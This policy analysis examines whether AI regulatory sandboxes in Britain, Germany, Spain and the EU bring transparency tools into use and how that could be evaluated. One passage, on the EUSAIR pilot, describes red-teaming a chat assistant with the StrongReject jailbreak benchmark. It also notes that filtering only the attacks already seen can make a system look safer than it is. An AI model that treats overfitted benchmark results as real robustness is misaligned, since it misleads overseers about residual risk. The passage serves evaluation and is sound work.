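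Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, uses its sandbox, the AI Airlock, mainly to learn where its rules fit AI badly. The second phase, on AI as a medical device, ran from April 2025 to May 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* presents seven case studies, lessons from an independent evaluation and recommendations for changing the rules. Any manufacturer can read the report, but it isn't formal guidance, so other manufacturers can't rely on it as the regulator's official position. An authority running an AI Act sandbox would need each participant's agreement to publish that participant's exit report, but it could describe general lessons in its own annual report.

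## Whether sandboxes bring transparency tools into use

Under Article 58 of the AI Act, quoted by Buscemi and colleagues, sandboxes must help develop tools for "testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining dimensions of AI systems", as well as give legal advice. The lender's sandbox plan includes one such tool, which checks whether the changes the lender suggests to refused applicants would have led to approval. The tool will have come into use if the lender still runs it after the project ends, or if other lenders adopt it.

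The argument that sandboxes lead to such results runs as follows:

1. Authorities don't yet know what evidence to ask for, and companies don't know what to produce.
2. Companies hesitate to show an authority their unsolved problems.
3. A supervised trial eases both difficulties, because the two sides work on a real system under terms that limit the risk of a fine.
4. The lessons spread to companies and authorities that took no part.
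5. Therefore, sandboxes bring transparency tools into use.

The argument also holds only if companies keep using a tool without supervision. The lender could learn a lot from its check and still stop running it to save money once it has its exit report.

### Uncertainty about evidence

This uncertainty came up often when Britain's FCA proposed AI Live Testing, a scheme that helps firms test AI systems they are ready to use in the market. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. Respondents asked whether a model must be right 90% or 95% of the time, and whether it must match or outperform the people who now do the job. Some said firms are cautious because no explicit guidelines explain how financial rules apply to AI models.

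Only 15 of the responses came from regulated firms. The others included consultancies, AI specialists and sellers of compliance software, some of which could profit from more testing. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for the scheme, but the uncertainty they describe is probably real, because authorities report it too. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, ran a simulated AI Act sandbox with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse, and described it in *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, which the German research centre ZEVEDI published in April 2026. The three authorities found the wording of the Act open to wide interpretation, and much of their work concerned how it overlaps with the GDPR and the rules for medical devices.

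Some of the FCA's respondents suggested using trials to find out when consistently good results are enough, even if nobody can explain a model step by step. A sandbox suits this question because the authority can observe the results directly. But good results are only part of what a lender has to prove. Even if a low default rate satisfied a supervisor worried about losses, a refused applicant would still have a right to know the reasons.

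### Reluctance to disclose

Companies in the German pilot were particularly concerned about confidentiality. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends settling such questions precisely in advance, in writing if necessary. The pilot did not resolve the harder question of how an authority may use what it learned from one company when it later advises a competitor. In Britain, respondents wanted the FCA to keep AI Live Testing separate from its supervision of firms.

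So companies do hesitate to disclose, but the same hesitation may keep them out of sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists confidentiality among the reasons developers may prefer other routes to compliance. The other reasons are that a sandbox can't relax the rules and that taking part creates no presumption that a system complies.

Protection from fines also doesn't help a firm get information from a supplier outside the sandbox. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to give details of their algorithms, known biases or margins of error. As a result, some firms use only models they built themselves. If the lender entered a sandbox with its chat assistant, it could promise the authority complete openness and still be able to tell it little about the underlying model. A few respondents wanted AI Live Testing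 to explore a firm's responsibilities in this situation.

### The EUSAIR pilot

EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates sandbox pilots across member states, ran a trial that shows what supervised testing can add. It tested an Italian startup's chat assistant, which helps organisations write data protection impact assessments. These assessments examine the risks that a planned use of personal data poses to people. The user answers questions in English, French or Italian, and the assistant uses a language model to produce the assessment.

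A product manager and a developer represented the startup, and EUSAIR supplied legal experts. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, which develops the Configurator, supplied the technical tester and used the trial to try out parts of that software. Buscemi and colleagues describe two tests:

- StrongReject, an existing benchmark, measured how well the assistant resisted inputs designed to make it break its rules.
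- A new test, which the team wrote for this project, measured how well different models completed the assessments in different languages.

In the first run of StrongReject, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. The startup added safeguards, and the results improved in a later run. The team stored both runs with the legal experts' views on the remaining risk, generated a report from these records, and attached it to EUSAIR's official exit report.

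This is a good result for a trial, because the startup found and reduced a weakness while the product was still easy to change. Buscemi and colleagues don't report the attacks' success rates or the results of the language test, so it is hard to tell how much the system's resistance to attacks improved. Repeating the same benchmark can also make a system look safer than it is. If 30 of 100 attacks succeed and a developer writes filters for those 30, the second run may show no successes even though a slightly different attack would still work. A fairer second run would include attacks the developer had never seen.

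The technical, legal and domain experts interpreted the same results differently. For example, if an attack succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a developer might consider the system robust, while a lawyer might ask whether that one success could expose someone's medical history. The software showed them all the results, but they still had to decide what the results meant.

The only software written specially for the project was the language test, its link to the common data format and a report template. Another sandbox would therefore probably need little extra work to reuse the parts of the Configurator that the pilot tried. However, the team ran both tests outside the Configurator and imported the results. Without audit logs, an authority couldn't have confirmed that nobody had changed a result before it reached the report.

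The pilot also had no real authority. The EUSAIR consortium played that role, so the startup's openness is weak evidence of how much a company would reveal to a body that can fine it. The people who built the software wrote the account, and they don't report whether the startup kept using either test. Neither test examined whether an explanation was true. The pilot is best understood as evidence that several parties can work from one set of test results.

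### Trials in Germany, Spain and Britain

The German simulation lasted about five months and involved two medical-device companies. The authorities had planned schedules for both cases, but neither company had legally compliant test data, so no technical testing took place. The companies received exit reports with recommendations and a roadmap. The Bundesnetzagentur now advises authorities to check that suitable data exist before they accept a project. It also found that companies often expect legal counsel, which a sandbox doesn't provide.

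Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the experience enabled the Spanish authority, AESIA, to publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the AI Act. This supports the claim that authorities learn from trials what to ask for, but it doesn't yet show that companies produce better documentation as a result. The duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so most companies have had no legal need to act on the guidelines.

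In Britain, the FCA runs AI Live Testing with Advai, which specialises in automated testing of AI systems (FCA, 2026). They help firms with questions about managing risks and monitoring a system once it is in use. The scheme has accepted two groups of firms. The first had seven members, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second started in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year. It has eight members, including Barclays, UBS and the credit agency Experian, and its projects range from detecting money laundering to giving consumers insights into their credit scores.

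The table compares these trials with EUSAIR's and with the AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for medical devices.

| Trial | What it tried | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| EUSAIR | Two tests of a chat assistant, with a shared dashboard and report | The startup added safeguards, and the report became part of the exit report |
| Germany | Regulatory guidance for two companies, without technical tests | Individual roadmaps and published advice for authorities |
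| Spain | Supervised work on 12 high-risk systems | Guidelines for companies in general |
| AI Live Testing | Automated testing and help with live monitoring | Material for the FCA's examples of good practice, with an evaluation due in early 2027 |
| AI Airlock | Case studies of AI in medical devices | A public report, which is not formal guidance |

The outcomes in the right-hand column are mostly documents. Documents can change what companies do, but none of these outcomes shows that a company was still using a particular transparency tool a year later.

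### How the lessons spread

The FCA has gone further than most authorities in sharing what it learns. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in using AI. They include 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Several findings concern transparency. Some firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation and made them harder to audit, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Others assumed that AI-written text was clear without checking whether customers understood it. One firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

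Any lender could copy that last idea in a week. The FCA's wider guidance on explanations is also practical. It accepts that firms can't always explain a complex system in technical detail, but it wants consumers to know when a firm uses AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) adds that the FCA is concerned about firms giving consumers technical explanations they can't understand. This guidance may improve many explanations, but it could also lead a firm to describe its technology instead of giving the reasons for a decision, which would do little to help someone who wants to know why she was refused.

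How much of this came from sandboxes is unclear. The FCA drew its examples from two schemes, AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, but also from ordinary supervision and conversations with industry. It might have discovered firms' poor record-keeping through supervision rather than through either scheme.

In November 2026 the FCA also launched the AI Spotlight Observatory, a public website with practical uses of AI from more than 200 organisations across 150 areas of activity. Firms can compare projects and ask the developers for a demonstration. This should help spread ideas, but firms apply to appear on the site, so they have a reason to present their successes. The lender would probably learn more from an equivalent collection of failed tests. It could include, for instance, a check of counterfactual explanations that failed because the model was updated between the refusal and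 the test.

### Funding and survival

The best-known evidence for sandboxes is about fundraising. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* cites an independent study in which firms from its sandbox were 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers and raised 15% more investment on average. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that the study compared participants with similar firms outside the sandbox. This comparison makes the study more informative than a count of success stories. Ahern cites research that found more venture investment in financial technology in countries that had introduced sandboxes.

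Even if these effects are real and the extra money helps firms survive, that wouldn't show that their systems are more transparent. Investors may value a place in the sandbox because it makes a regulatory surprise less likely, without reading any of the explanations the firm gives its customers. And if a startup finds that its explanations are false and withdraws the product, the sandbox has done its job, even though the startup may go bankrupt.

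The FCA's original aims for the sandbox explain the focus of the research. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the sandbox was meant to get products to market faster, improve access to finance, let firms test more products, and build in consumer safeguards. The safeguards are the aim closest to transparency, but the funding study measures access to finance.

Applications to the FCA's main sandbox rose from 52 to 142 in a year, as the FCA's *Theme 4* reports, and eight out of ten firms that used its innovation services called them useful. These figures suggest that firms get something they want, which could be better testing, quicker authorisation or a logo to show investors. They don't show whether sandboxes bring transparency tools into use.

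### Capacity, capture and the choice of participants

Sandboxes take a lot of work and help few companies directly. In Germany, three public bodies and five supporting organisations spent about five months on two companies. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which provides data, computing power and AI software to firms at an early stage, accepted 23 firms from 132 applications in its first round and 21 organisations from 199 in its second. Ahern cites the World Bank's view that innovation hubs and similar services may help far more small firms, and sooner.

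The cost is easier to defend if each project answers a question that many companies share. For that reason the Bundesnetzagentur would accept only projects that raise legal uncertainties that matter to other companies and that a participant couldn't resolve by asking a lawyer. The lender's check of its explanations would be a good candidate, since every lender that gives counterfactual explanations could use it. Outside testers can supply technical skills, as they did in the EUSAIR pilot and at the FCA, although the authority still needs staff who can question their results.

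Close cooperation also risks capture, in which an authority comes to see a problem as the company sees it. Staff who have spent nine months helping the lender design a test will probably find it hard to call the test a failure. Governments add to the pressure because they hope sandboxes will attract AI companies, which may pick the country with the least demanding sandbox. The OECD, as Buscemi and colleagues summarise it, recommends involving consumers and civil society to avoid capture. It also helps to set the pass mark before the test and to have officials who didn't work on the project review the exit report. Neither measure would stop a government from instructing its authority to be lenient.

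Another complaint is that the companies in sandboxes are unusual. The AI Act gives priority to small firms, but The Regulatory Review reports doubts about whether they have the legal expertise to apply and take part. The German pilot reinforces these doubts, since applicants are expected to bring technical documentation, software ready to test, and competent staff with enough time. Large banks will also volunteer, as AI Live Testing shows. But all volunteers have agreed to let an authority watch them, so these schemes reveal little about companies that would refuse.

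Some lessons from volunteers apply more widely than others. A test that exposes false explanations at a cooperative lender should also work at an uncooperative one, if the authority can get access to the model. But how honestly volunteers report their own failures is a poor guide to how other firms will behave.

### Confidential results

A tool can't spread if the report on it stays secret, and an exit report under the AI Act becomes public only if the company agrees. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests attaching a summary that the authority can publish, with general lessons and no company secrets.

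For the lender, such a summary could describe the check, the number of applications it used and the kind of fault it found, without naming the lender or revealing its formula. Other lenders need to know that an applicant who makes the stated change may still be refused, and how to test for this, but they don't need to know who made the mistake. The method works less well in a small market. If only one lender in a country uses bank transactions to score applicants, readers will know which company the summary describes.

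A published summary could also be too vague to use. For example, "companies should test their explanations" reveals none of the lender's secrets, but a competitor couldn't build a test from it. It would be more useful to publish the test code and an artificial set of loan applications on which the test should fail.

### A slow start

In August 2025, Ahern counted one AI Act sandbox in operation, Spain's. Five other member states were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. In May 2026, when the EU's institutions agreed to postpone the sandbox deadline by a year, The Regulatory Review still counted one.

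Ahern lists 19 EU member states with sandboxes for financial technology, and Norway and the UK had set up sandboxes for AI products by 2022. Officials in these countries have experience in selecting firms and agreeing on plans. They have less experience with the AI Act's combination of product safety and fundamental rights, and a financial supervisor may never have had to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

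The delay makes it less likely that authorities will learn from sandboxes what to ask for before the high-risk duties begin. A sandbox that opens at the August 2027 deadline is unlikely to have finished its first project by December. Authorities could reduce the effect of the delay by using Spain's guidelines and repeating tests from earlier pilots.

### Models that participants don't control

Sandboxes are poorly suited to the most capable language models. In the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, Anthropic supplies its model Claude to the participants, so the FCA observes the firms that build products with Claude rather than Anthropic itself. These firms can test how their products behave, but they can't show the FCA how Anthropic trained the model or what happens inside it.

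Respondents told the FCA that suppliers may also change a model without notifying their customers. Sandbox results for the old model may then no longer apply. Respondents added that firms often evaluate a model in a single setting but in practice connect it to other models and tools, which may change how it behaves.

A sandbox can still help if it gives the lender a test to repeat after each update. Participants that rent the same model could also ask its supplier for documents together, and the supplier would find that harder to refuse than a request from one small customer. An authority needs the supplier's cooperation, or the legal power to demand it, to examine the model's training or internals. The AI Office has that power, and the outside assessors who work inside OpenAI have access by agreement.

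### What a convincing evaluation would measure

Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work at all. To find out whether they bring transparency tools into use, an evaluation would have to follow companies after they leave and ask:

- Does the company still run the tool a year later, on the current version of its system?
- Has a result from the tool led the company to repair, limit or withdraw a system?
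- When an independent tester checks a sample of explanations, are more of them true than at similar companies outside the sandbox?
- Do officials reach better decisions with the new evidence than with the old?
- Have companies that took no part adopted the tool?

Comparing sandbox participants with other companies is the difficult part, because authorities choose the most promising applicants, who might have kept good records anyway. When more companies qualify than the sandbox can take, the authority could choose among equally strong applicants by lot. The companies admitted and those turned away would then be alike on average, so a large enough difference between them a year later would probably be an effect of the sandbox.

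Suppose 60 companies qualify for 20 places, and the evaluators want to know whether the winners are more likely to be testing their explanations a year later. If about half of all companies would be doing so, the smallest difference that they would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/20 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.38

or 38 percentage points. One round could reveal only a very large effect. Five such rounds together, with 100 winners and 200 losers, would bring this down to about 17 points. Several countries could pool their results to get there sooner, as long as they measured the same thing.

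The evaluators would also have to count companies that closed or withdrew their product. Suppose 20 companies leave a sandbox, eight drop the product they tested, and nine of the remaining 12 still use the tool. The usage rate is 75% among those 12 but 45% among all 20. Any companies that withdrew their product because the tool had exposed a serious fault belong in a separate category, since the tool affected their decision.

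In *FS25/5* (2025), the FCA promises an evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027. It could show which tests the firms found useful and what they changed during the trial. It will come too early to show what the second group does once the support ends, because those firms were due to finish only a few months before. The FCA could find out by asking them again in 2028 and checking a sample of their test records.
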